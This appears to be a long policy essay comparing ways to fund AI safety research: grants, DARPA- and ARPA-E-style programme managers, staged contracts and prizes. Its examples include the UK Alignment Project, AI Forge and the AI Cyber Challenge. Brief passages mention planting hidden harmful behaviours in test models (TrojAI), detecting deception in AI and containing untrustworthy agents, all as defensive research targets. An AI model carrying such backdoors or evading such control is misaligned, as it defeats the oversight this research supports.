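Critics of grants worry that free researchers drift towards work that journal editors like, which may not be what the funder needs. This study can't settle that question because it mostly measures success by citations. Howard Hughes discourages quantity for its own sake by letting its scientists submit only five papers for renewal, although they publish an average of 29 in their first five years. But they still have to impress other academics. An AI safety agency may care more about well-maintained testing software,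 or a careful report that a method failed, than about a widely cited paper.

### A lemonade stand

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning people to pay schemes. In their main experiment, volunteers at a Harvard laboratory ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district. The best strategy was to sell a very different lemonade at a school, but the players had to discover this themselves.

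| How the player was paid | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if early profits are too low | 45% |
| The same, with a $2.50 payment if the game ends early | 65% |

Players who earned a share of all their profits often stayed in the business district and adjusted the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage could explore without losing money, but they were less systematic. Only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who earned a share of later profits.

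The fixed wage, the scheme most like a simple grant, did clearly worse than delayed performance pay. It did better than ordinary performance pay, but the evidence for that is weak because a gap this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time if the two schemes worked equally well. The experiment therefore supports Manso's combination of patience and later rewards more than it supports paying people and leaving them alone.

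The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of delayed pay, and a small payment restored some of it. The size of this effect depends on the experiment's design. Players could reach the required profit with the old strategy, so the threat mainly affected those who explored. More importantly, the computer reported each round's profit immediately, whereas an alignment researcher may work for a year without learning whether an idea would make a powerful model safer.

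### Letting firms choose the problem

A funder can also leave people free to choose what to work on. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies a US Air Force programme of research awards for small firms. Traditionally, the Air Force named the technology it wanted, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began "open" competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

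The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Because winners differ from losers, the study used regression discontinuity, comparing firms that scored just above the cut-off for an award with firms just below it. Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the available budget set the cut-off, which made it hard for any one official to raise a favoured firm above it.

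Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a Defense Department contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points. It raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Awards for specified topics had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, though they were worth about $150,000 each, compared with $50,000 for open awards. They made firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme, which officials see as a sign that firms are living off research awards instead of making something the military uses.

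The cut-off method accounts for differences between winners and losers, but the two types of competition also attracted different applicants. Firms in the open competitions tended to be younger and closer to technology hubs such as Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues checked in three ways whether this explained the results. They adjusted for firms' characteristics and technologies, looked separately at firms that had previously applied for specified topics, and compared more and less precise specified topics. Openness still seemed to help in each case. For example, awards for less precise topics increased patenting more.

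The Small Business Technology Council, a trade body for firms with a stake in the traditional programme, complained that an early version of the study did not compare the open awards with that programme (SBTC 2022). The 2024 version estimates the effects of both. One of its four authors, Rathje, works for the Air Force, so the study isn't fully independent either. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022), an audit for Congress, reported success in some areas. Congress was persuaded enough to require every part of the Defense Department with a small-business research programme to run at least one open competition a year.

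These results support leaving the topic open, but they provide little evidence on paying for effort. The open awards studied were small, lasted three months and ended with a report, and the large rewards came later from customers and investors. Many firms were adapting technology they were already developing for private buyers, which helps explain why the military ended up using it. Few alignment researchers have a similar private market for their work.

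### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, its grant programme for outside researchers, in July 2025 with £15m, and funding had grown to £27m by the time it announced the first awards in February 2026. Its partners include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, among them ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contribute. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the remaining funders as the Canadian research institute CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, which could create a conflict of interest.

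The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m and averaged about £450,000. Only around 7% of applicants got money, so the funders relied heavily on their ability to pick good proposals.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria:

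- The work must be relevant to preventing harm from misaligned AI.
- The plan must be feasible within its time and budget.
- The idea must go beyond small improvements to existing work.
- The work must have tangible outputs and a route to practical use.
- The team must have the skills to deliver it at a reasonable cost.

Applicants had to pass all five. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", an expert from UK AISI. A separate panel then assessed the final versions, so that sponsors weren't judging proposals they had helped to write.

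The winning projects would be hard to buy as finished products. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, including what those systems should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results may be easier to predict.

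### Less freedom than the name suggests

The terms of the grants are much stricter than those of Howard Hughes. DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard agreement for projects the department funds itself, bars recipients from changing the funded work. A researcher would need DSIT's written consent to drop two agreed projects and concentrate on a third, as Capecchi did. Other funders in the coalition can set different terms.

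| | Howard Hughes | NIH standard grant | Alignment Project grant from DSIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it funds | A person | A project | A project |
| Usual length | Five years, often renewed | Three to five years | Four to six months recommended |
| Changing direction | Researcher decides | Limited between reviews | Needs DSIT's consent |
| If funding stops early | Two further years of support | No comparable support | 30 working days' notice |

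The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends six to 24 months for projects in the wider programme. The grants cover all eligible costs, including staff, computing and some overheads. Researchers can ask for more money, but the funders don't have to agree. If the team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless the team has a good reason.

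DSIT can stop a failing line of research that it funds through a grant, although critics say that grants leave a government unable to do this. It reviews each grant every month and can cut it, change the performance measures or end it without proving that the researchers did anything wrong. If it decides that progress is unsatisfactory, it can also demand repayment of some or all of the money. Critics could more reasonably object that these powers may discourage the risky work that grants are supposed to encourage. The laboratory experiment suggests that people explore less when early failure could end their funding, although DSIT may rarely use its powers.

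Grant-makers have set the tighter terms because public money requires some control and a short project limits the loss if an idea fails. Monthly reviews can also help researchers if the sponsor gives useful technical advice, since timely feedback is part of what Manso recommends. But six months is a short time to try a risky idea, fail and recover.

Another objection is that grants produce papers nobody uses. The Alignment Project also accepts code, experiments and prototypes. Researchers own what they create, but DSIT gets a free licence to use it and to let others use it. The coalition includes several of the companies most likely to apply the results, and some of its private funders may invest in commercial versions. These arrangements make adoption easier, but AI companies don't have to try the methods grantees develop. The Air Force firms at least had to look for a military partner interested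 in buying their technology.

It is too early to judge the programme by its research. A two-year project that began soon after the awards would finish in 2028, and the value of some of the most useful ideas may take longer to become clear.

UK AISI has also run smaller programmes. Its Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on how society can withstand failures and misuse of AI, and its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Challenge Fund originally paid researchers only when they finished. After applicants complained, UK AISI switched to monthly payments, partly to help small organisations with cash flow. Researchers still have to spend the money before claiming it back, as they normally do in the Alignment Project, so a team without savings can struggle even when the government has promised to cover all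 its costs.

When the government announced the first Alignment Project awards, it said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Changing plans is reasonable if officials find a better use for the money, but a researcher who can't count on another round has less reason to spend the first grant on an idea that may take several attempts.

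## The case for expert programme managers

Britain's DSIT can end a safety grant that is going badly, and supporters of expert programme managers would build the whole purchase around that power. They argue that when nobody knows how hard the work is, the most valuable thing a government can buy is the right to learn a little before deciding what to do next. They would leave these decisions to a technical expert inside the funding agency, because an official who can't tell a promising result from a poor one will decide badly.

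Suppose a new method for detecting deception in AI models has a 20% chance of working. A first phase costs £2m and shows whether it does. Finishing the method costs another £8m, and a working version is worth £30m to the government. If the government commits to the whole project at the start, it loses £4m on average (0.2 × £30m − £10m). If it can stop after the first phase, it spends the £8m only when the method works, and its average gain is

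0.2 × (£30m − £8m) − £2m = £2.4m

The right to stop has turned a project that nobody should fund into one worth funding.

This assumes that whoever decides always reads the first-phase results correctly. If q is the chance that they make the right call, whether or not the method works, the average gain becomes

0.2 × q × £22m − 0.8 × (1 − q) × £8m − £2m

This is positive only when q is above about 78%. A manager who is right 90% of the time gains £1.3m on average. One who is right 70% of the time loses £0.8m on average, so the government would have done better to leave the project alone.

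The right to stop is worth more when several teams try different methods at once and the government finishes only one that works. With a manager who always judges correctly, the figures are:

| Teams in the first phase | Chance that at least one method works | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | £2.4m |
| 2 | 36% | £3.9m |
| 3 | 49% | £4.7m |
| 4 | 59% | £5.0m |
| 5 | 67% | £4.8m |

A fifth team costs more than it adds. The gain also depends on the teams taking different approaches. If four teams rely on the same mistaken assumption, they all fail, and in the extreme case where their methods always succeed or fail together, the government loses £3.6m on average. This is another reason to let one person choose the whole set of projects, since a panel that ranks proposals one at a time can easily pick four versions of the same idea.

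### How a DARPA programme works

The US government created DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency later funded the computer network that grew into the internet. Agencies modelled on it include IARPA for intelligence, ARPA-E for energy, ARPA-H for health and Britain's ARIA.

DARPA hires scientists and engineers from universities, companies and government laboratories, usually for three to five years. A new manager has to persuade the agency's leaders to pay for a programme. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, left a list of questions that managers still have to answer:

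- What is the aim, in words a non-specialist would understand?
- How do people tackle the problem today, and where do they get stuck?
- What is new about this approach, and why might it work?
- Who would benefit, and how much?
- What could go wrong?
- How much money and time will it take?
- Which tests, halfway through and at the end, will show whether it is working?

The last question matters most for a contract, because the manager has to say before any research starts how they would recognise failure. This is easy in some fields. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes an ARPA-E programme that set out in 2010 to develop electric-car batteries costing no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when typical ones cost $800 to $1,200. Alignment research has no comparable unit for honesty, so a manager would have to choose a narrower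 target, such as finding bad behaviours deliberately planted in a test model.

Once the leaders approve the programme, the manager publishes a call that sets goals and leaves the methods to the applicants. Several teams then start in parallel. DARPA often writes the later phases into each agreement as options, so it can stop funding a team by declining the next option, without breaking a contract. Each phase typically ends with a "go/no-go" test, a target the team must reach to continue.

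The manager often pays a separate group to build and run these tests, so that the research teams don't mark their own work. IARPA did this in TrojAI, its programme on hidden triggers in AI models. For an interpretability programme, the test group might train 50 models, plant a harmful behaviour in half of them and ask each team to identify which ones. The target might be 70% accuracy in the first phase and 90% on larger models in the second.

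An expert programme manager can judge a team by more than whether it met its target. The manager visits the teams and reads their results, and may know that a team that missed the target with 65% has found something real, while one that met it with 72% has exploited a flaw in the test. The manager can end a team's work, move its money to another team or give it six more months. ARIA has used similar authority to cancel an £18m award. A fixed-price contract would reward the team that scored 72%, and the manager would need the contractor's agreement to do otherwise.

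A DARPA programme ends after a few years. DARPA does not normally operate what it develops, so the manager also has to find a military service, another agency or a company willing to take over the work. DARPA calls this handover "transition".

### Evidence from ARPA-E

Most of the large literature on DARPA relies on interviews and case histories. ARPA-E offers better data because it asks outside experts to score every proposal and then lets its programme directors overrule them. The directors serve three-year terms, during which they design a programme, read the outside reviews and the applicants' replies, and recommend which projects to fund. The agency's head makes the formal decision and nearly always follows their recommendations.

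Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. For each programme, they worked out which proposals the agency would have funded if it had chosen those with the highest average reviewer scores. Of 165 completed projects, worth $393m, 55% would have been rejected. That share would have been closer to 69% if the programme directors had ignored the scores, so they paid some attention to the reviewers but often disagreed with them.

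When two proposals had the same average score, the directors tended to pick the one that divided the reviewers. A high score from one enthusiast raised a proposal's chances, while a low score from a critic made little difference after controlling for the highest score. Directors also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers called "creative". Supporters of the model would hope for this, because a panel that averages scores tends to reject any idea that some experts dislike.

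The projects that directors had chosen despite low scores did as well on average as the others. By the end of the study, three-quarters of all 165 projects had produced a publication, filed a patent application or made some commercial progress, such as attracting private investment, but only 8% had done all three.

If reviewers' scores predict success, the directors must have spotted something the reviewers missed, because the rescued projects should otherwise have done worse. But if the scores predict very little, the directors could have done just as well by picking low-scoring projects at random. Goldstein and Kearney cite mixed evidence from NIH grants. One study found that better scores went with more publications and citations, but a later one found that this held only for the very best scores. Goldstein and Kearney also could not follow the high-scoring projects that ARPA-E turned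 down, which may have done better than those it chose. Kearney works for a venture firm that invests in some companies ARPA-E has funded.

Programme managers also have to manage the projects they choose. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, found that programme directors often changed projects, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that directors shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut. Directors may have correctly identified the weak projects, but a cut can also damage a project that would otherwise have worked.

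In the 2024 study, ARPA-E's directors could end projects early, but on average they gave them more time and money, which fits poorly with the idea of ruthless managers. The average project was meant to last 2.2 years and lasted 2.7, and its award grew from $2.14m to $2.38m. Some extensions were probably sensible, since research can run late for good reasons. Others may have come from a reluctance to give up, and the averages can't separate the two.

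Early publications and patents are also weak evidence of whether anyone used the technology. A *Nature Energy* study by Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 clean-energy startups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. These firms patented more than both rejected applicants and similar startups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than other clean-energy startups. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out startups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*. Goldstein stressed in the same article that the agency's risky bets had done no worse than safer ones, contrary to what its political opponents tend to assume.

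*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) proposes that this kind of agency suits problems where the research serves a clear mission, the technology is young and has room to improve quickly, and the existing system of companies and funders is failing to move good ideas forward. Interpretability meets the first two conditions fairly well. The third is less certain, because the leading AI companies have their own interpretability teams, and a manager who doesn't know what those teams have already tried could spend a year repeating it. More theoretical alignment research is young enough, but its mission is hard to turn into tests.

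### How the model can fail

The most obvious weakness is that everything depends on one person's judgement. A manager who is free to rescue a creative proposal is also free to back a friend or a pet theory, and a government that hires a poor manager may not find out for years. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), an official review, describes the directors' authority and active management as important to the agency, but warns that they don't guarantee success.

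People who have worked in such agencies reply that a manager is less alone than it appears. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* describes colleagues attacking each other's plans before the agency commits money, and leaders who hold staff to account for taking enough risk. Short terms also give managers less reason to build up a record of safe choices, because someone leaving in three years has no career at the agency to protect. The National Academies note that the law that set up ARPA-E also makes it part of the job to recommend ending failing projects.

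These safeguards depend on the agency being able to hire good people. For AI safety, that means persuading researchers to leave companies that pay several times a government salary. It also means managing conflicts of interest, because the best candidates will often have worked for the companies whose models they want to test, and may hope to return.

Short terms also mean that knowledge leaves with the manager. If a director with a three-year term spends the first year designing a programme, and its projects last 2.7 years, a successor will have to decide how many of them end. The successor may not know why a team got an extension, or which ideas the first director considered and rejected. Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reports that the National Academies therefore urged ARPA-E to compile lessons from all its projects, including those it had ended. In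 AI safety, a record of failed methods could save other researchers years, but neither a departing manager nor an embarrassed team has much reason to write one.

Adam Russell, who spent 11 years at ARPA-style agencies and then helped to set up ARPA-H, makes the same point in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He wants failures that others can understand and learn from, and admits how little anyone knows about what makes these agencies work. One reply, in the same journal's *Embracing Intelligible Failure*, agrees that a very high success rate would suggest that an agency was choosing problems that were too easy. That is reasonable, but tolerating failure makes bad managers harder to identify. If every project in a programme fails, the manager could be ambitious or incompetent, and only a good record of why each project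 failed would show which.

The last common failure comes after the research succeeds, when a method passes every test but nobody wants to pay for the next step. ARPA-E met this problem often enough to start a programme of larger follow-on awards, worth $2.5m to $19.9m each. By January 2021 it had given $70m to ten projects, according to ITIF, a Washington think tank. More money helps a battery company build a factory, but it would do less for a safety method that slows an AI model down, because AI companies would still have to want the method. A manager can improve the odds of adoption by involving likely users from the start, as the newest American programme for AI safety research tries to do.

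### AI Forge

AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science outside medicine. The two agencies developed it with CAISSI after the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a similar programme. It pays university teams to work on interpretability, control (keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set) and robustness against deliberate attack.

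DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's first research agenda, set out 15 challenges, five in each area, ranging from explaining what causes a model's decisions to containing an AI agent that may not be trustworthy. DARPA drew them up after a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and senior AI officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit, and it hopes that early research will reduce the risk enough for companies to invest. In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge said that the research needs both the companies' huge computing resources and the universities' depth, and that neither side can easily supply both.

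NSF said at the launch that the agencies intend to revise the challenges every six months. By October the list had changed a good deal. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, from the company that runs the programme's website, lists nine challenges in four areas. The new area, assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system and how to check scientific results that go beyond human expertise. Control now includes AI systems that carry out research on their own. Two of the original challenges, on poisoned training data and on systems that keep learning after release, no longer have their own headings.

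DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information published on 1 June, described projects of up to a year costing from $750,000 to "$3M or higher", with several awards a year. It asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of being chosen, and if not, what had held it up. The question makes sense because six months spent agreeing terms would be at least half as long as the project itself. DARPA says nearly 130 institutions replied.

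The first round was smaller than that range suggested. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5m per project, including overheads. A university that charges overheads of 50% on top of its direct costs would have $1m to spend on the research. Computing doesn't count towards the cap. Teams estimate how much computing or model access they need, and the programme supplies it through the cloud, so a project that turns out to need more computing doesn't necessarily have to cut its staff.

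The steps from application to result are:

1. Riverside Research, a nonprofit that administers the programme, sends the call to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum.
2. Each university submits one proposal of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. A governing council chooses which teams to invite to a "Pitch Day", where they present their plans.
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university.
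5. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Lead and co-lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, but other foreign researchers can take part with approval. National laboratories can't participate, even as partners. Teams should release their work under Apache 2.0 or a similarly permissive open-source licence, which lets companies use and adapt it freely. This removes one barrier to adoption, although a university that hoped to sell its method may decide not to apply.

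AI Forge has a programme manager, but a council makes the choices that a DARPA manager would normally make alone. Its sponsors include the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, so its research may find users more easily than research from a programme run by one expert. But the council may also bring back the caution that individual discretion is supposed to avoid. ARPA-E's directors funded proposals that experts disagreed about, and a council that needs broad agreement would probably reject many of these.

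The limit of one proposal per university adds to this. It keeps the council's workload manageable, but each university has to choose which of its researchers may apply, and its administration has to endorse the choice. A strange idea from a junior researcher could lose to a conventional one from a famous professor before anyone in government sees it.

The programme also leaves little room for a staged contract. Because projects last only a year, the government loses at most $1.5m, plus computing, if one fails. But the published steps end with the demonstration, with no second phase. Riverside expects a new call about every six months, so a successful team might apply again, against new competitors and perhaps for a different list of challenges. Buyers usually stage research so they can spend much more on whatever works, but AI Forge has so far arranged only the cheap first stage. GovSignals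 tells applicants to submit a rough cost estimate, but it hasn't specified in its published answers who pays if the work costs more.

In late August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge* says the first round has closed, and the company promised the schedule for the next one on 23 October. Neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have announced a winning team since. If the first teams start around the end of the year, they will demonstrate their results around the end of 2027, after the agencies have had time to revise the challenges at least twice more.

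### Other ways to stage the money

DARPA's CLARA programme takes a more traditional approach to a related problem. Machine learning systems are hard to explain and check, which slows their use by the military. CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer works through explicit logical steps that people can inspect. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes two kinds of work: developing the combined methods, and building a software library so that different teams' methods fit together. DARPA expects the teams to produce open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

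CLARA funds work on one technical idea, combining learning with explicit logic, while AI Forge lists problems and lets universities propose the ideas. Focusing on one idea makes CLARA easier to manage, because the teams build compatible parts that the manager can compare directly. But it also means the projects share an assumption, like the four teams in the earlier example. If the idea doesn't work for the large models that companies sell, most of the projects will disappoint.

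The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, also run by DARPA, shows how far an agency can take staged payment, though it is unrelated to AI safety. DARPA wants to find out whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 that is worth more than it costs to run. In the first stage, a company gets up to $1m and six months to describe a credible machine. If DARPA is convinced, the company gets up to $15m and a year to defend its research plan in detail. In the third stage, it gets up to $300m, and outside experts test whether it can build the machine. If a company fails at the first stage, the government has spent at most $1m of a possible $316m, or about 0.3%.

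This works partly because the companies want the test. They have raised large sums from private investors, who will take DARPA's approval as a sign that the technology is real. An AI company has less to gain from letting outside experts look for deception in its models, since it could lose customers if the results were bad. The experts can also agree fairly well on what a useful quantum computer would have to do. A safety agency could copy the first stage immediately, by paying several teams up to £1m each to describe a method and the experiment that would prove it wrong, but it would find the third stage much harder to write.

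NSF has moved in the same direction with X-Labs, which funds whole teams through other transactions instead of its usual grants. Granted AI, a company that tracks funding opportunities, reports that a team can receive up to $1.5m in an initial phase and $50m a year in the next. Applicants write an eight-page proposal, and NSF invites some of them to defend their ideas in person, without relying on the written version. The oral defence is an easy way to check whether the people who will do the work understand it, which matters more now that an AI model can write a fluent proposal for anyone.

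| Programme | First step | If it goes well |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | 12 months, up to $1.5m in the first round | No second phase announced |
| Quantum Benchmarking Initiative | Six months, up to $1m | Up to $15m, then up to $300m |
| NSF X-Labs | Up to $1.5m | Up to $50m a year |

All three start with similar sums, so they limit an early loss about equally well, but they differ in how much a team gains from a good result. A university group with a promising interpretability method can expect another competition from AI Forge, while a quantum company that passes its first test can expect fifteen times as much money. Such large later payments give a company a strong reason to tell DARPA only the good news, which is also why the quantum programme needs outside experts to check the results.

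## The case for prizes and promises to buy

A DARPA programme manager has to choose teams before anyone has results, and may choose the wrong ones. With a prize, the government pays only for success, so it doesn't need to know in advance who can do the work or which method will succeed.

Supporters often cite Florence, where in 1418 the office in charge of building the cathedral held an open contest for a way to construct its huge dome. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) recounts that the office picked a design by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. AI safety is a young field, so its best ideas could also come from someone no grant panel would have chosen. Like a fixed price, a prize also discourages people who doubt they can succeed.

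### Contests without a checkable result

*Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) considers research in which the funder can't observe the work and a court can't verify the result, problems that also affect alignment research. A research tournament avoids these problems by promising a fixed prize to the best entry. The funder has to pay someone, so it gains nothing by pretending a good entry is bad, and a court only has to check that it paid.

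This protection disappears if the funder pays only when an entry meets a standard. A government that keeps its £1m if nobody succeeds has a reason to find fault with every entry, so researchers need a standard that an outsider can check. Paying for the best entry, whatever its quality, removes that reason, but the government may then pay for something useless.

Taylor also found that a funder should limit the number of entrants, because each researcher tries less hard as the number of rivals grows. In a textbook example, each team's chance of winning £1m equals its share of the teams' total spending. Two identical teams will each spend £250,000, but ten will each spend only £90,000, because each will probably lose. Total spending rises from £500,000 to £900,000, but the teams may duplicate much of the work.

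Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, found that in a large class of contests the funder does best by inviting two suppliers. Each develops an invention and then names the prize it wants, and the funder picks the better combination of quality and price. If one supplier is stronger, the funder should handicap it, since a supplier that expects to win easily has little reason to work hard. Che and Gale assume that suppliers can't sell their inventions elsewhere, which is true of much alignment research.

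Limiting entry to a contest can exclude the person who would have found the best solution. Boudreau and colleagues studied 9,661 software contests, in which groups of different sizes worked on the same problems. Extra rivals generally lowered performance but raised the chance of one exceptional solution. For the most uncertain problems, which drew on several areas of knowledge, the second effect was larger, so more entrants improved the best result. A government should therefore invite a few teams to build a standard test, but let many people attempt a problem that nobody knows how to approach.

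### When the problem may have no solution

Entrants may also give up because they come to doubt that anyone can succeed. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies what a funder should tell entrants about each other's progress.

Suppose two teams compete over two years for a £1m prize for building a reliable lie detector for AI models. There is a 50% chance that such a detector is possible. If it is, a team that works for a year has a 50% chance of building it that year. Each year of work costs a team £90,000.

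If the government announces the results after the first year and neither team has succeeded, each will lower its estimate that a detector is possible from 50% to 20%. A second year of work is then worth

0.2 × 0.5 × £750,000 = £75,000

on average. The £750,000 allows for the chance of splitting the prize with a rival that succeeds in the same year. Since the work costs £90,000, both teams stop.

Now suppose the government keeps the results secret until the end and divides the prize equally among all the teams that succeeded. A team that has failed knows nothing about its rival, so its estimate falls only to 33%. It expects a smaller share of the prize, £625,000, but the second year is worth

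0.33 × 0.5 × £625,000 = £104,000

and both teams continue. The chance that at least one succeeds over the two years rises from 37.5% to 47%, for the same £1m.

The government has to both keep the results secret and share the prize. If it keeps them secret but pays a single winner, the second year is worth only £62,500, because a rival may already have won. If it shares the prize but announces the results, the value stays at £75,000. Halac and colleagues also show that a public contest with one winner is best when everyone knows the problem can be solved, so the case for secrecy depends on real doubt about whether it can.

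Secrecy has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Safety researchers outside the contest could save time by learning which methods have failed, and contestants often want to publish. A funder could keep results secret until the deadline and then publish everything, including the failures, but in a two-year contest other researchers could wait a long time for them.

### Offering a contract instead of cash

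Many safety tools will need work after someone invents them. A deception detector built for one model may stop working on the next, so a government that wants to use it will have to pay for maintenance. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) examines whether such a buyer should reward the inventor with cash or with an advantage in winning the contract for the later work.

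Rewarding the inventor through the later contract can work better than paying cash, even though the inventor may not be the cheapest firm to do that work. Suppliers know their own costs and the buyer does not, so whichever firm wins the contract will make some profit anyway. The buyer can steer part of this profit towards the inventor at little cost.

For example, suppose the inventor and one rival could each maintain the detector for somewhere between £1m and £2m, with every cost in that range equally likely. The lower bid wins, and the government pays the winner the highest price it could have bid and still won. Now suppose the government treats the inventor's bid as £100,000 lower than it is. The inventor's average profit rises by about £55,000, but the government pays only about £14,000 more on average, because most of the inventor's gain comes out of its rival's profit. Giving the inventor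 £55,000 as a cash prize instead would cost the government the full amount.

Che and colleagues conclude that the buyer should use the contract first and add cash only for especially valuable inventions. The buyer should also favour an inventor less when the invention is less valuable, and even put the inventor of a poor one at a disadvantage. If the buyer knew every firm's costs, using only cash would be better.

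The result for inventions whose value can't be specified in a contract is more useful for safety research. The buyer promises in advance to favour the inventor if it goes ahead with the purchase, then decides whether to buy. It will buy only if the tool is worth the price, so the inventor has a reason to make a good one even though no court could measure its quality. South Korea uses a similar approach for unsolicited infrastructure proposals from companies. The proposer gets a bonus of 5% of the total score in the later competition, or 10% if the authority adopts the idea unchanged.

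A safety funder could offer a modest cash prize and give the winner preference in a later competition for a maintenance contract that it has already budgeted for. It should not guarantee the winner that contract, because a university team may be good at inventing a detector but bad at answering support requests for five years. In that case, a software firm should take over maintenance, and cash is the better reward for the team. The preference also gives researchers no incentive if they doubt that the maintenance budget will survive the next spending review.

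### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is the largest recent test of a government prize in a field close to AI safety. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, asked teams to build AI systems that find and fix security flaws in ordinary software without human help. The challenge shows what a government has to do to tie payment to results.

DARPA's *AIxCC* page gives the total prize money as $29.5m. Most of it reached the teams before the final.

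| Date | Who won money | Total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Seven small firms, $1m each to develop their systems | $7m |
| August 2024 | Seven semifinal winners, $2m each | $14m |
| August 2025 | Top three in the final: $4m, $3m and $1.5m | $8.5m |

DARPA first planned to support small firms through an ordinary research programme, but replaced that plan with the $1m prizes so that those firms could afford to compete (DARPA, 2023). It announced the winners five months before the semifinal, so the prizes were in effect payments under a staged contract.

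The semifinal cut 42 teams to seven. In the final, the systems ran autonomously for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A team earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed and up to six for a patch that fixed it. It could gain or lose up to seven points depending on how correctly it grouped its findings. A team earned fewer points the longer it took, and lost part of its score if it made many wrong submissions.

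The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Some of that improvement probably came from better AI models, which the teams would have had without a prize.

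DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at $152. That figure covers only computing and the use of AI models during the final, on which the teams spent $359,000 in total. It excludes the two years of development before the final.

The ranking was a poor guide to whose technology was best. Zhang and colleagues found that reliability mattered most. One finalist, Lacrosse, crashed, could not recover, and scored 9.6 points, against 392.8 for the winner, Team Atlanta. Another lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Theori would have come second without the penalty for wrong answers, which cost it $1.5m. A single standard technique could have found about half the planted flaws, and a team that had applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. A buyer of working software may be happy to reward reliability, but a buyer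 looking for a new idea could easily overlook one from a team that finished seventh.

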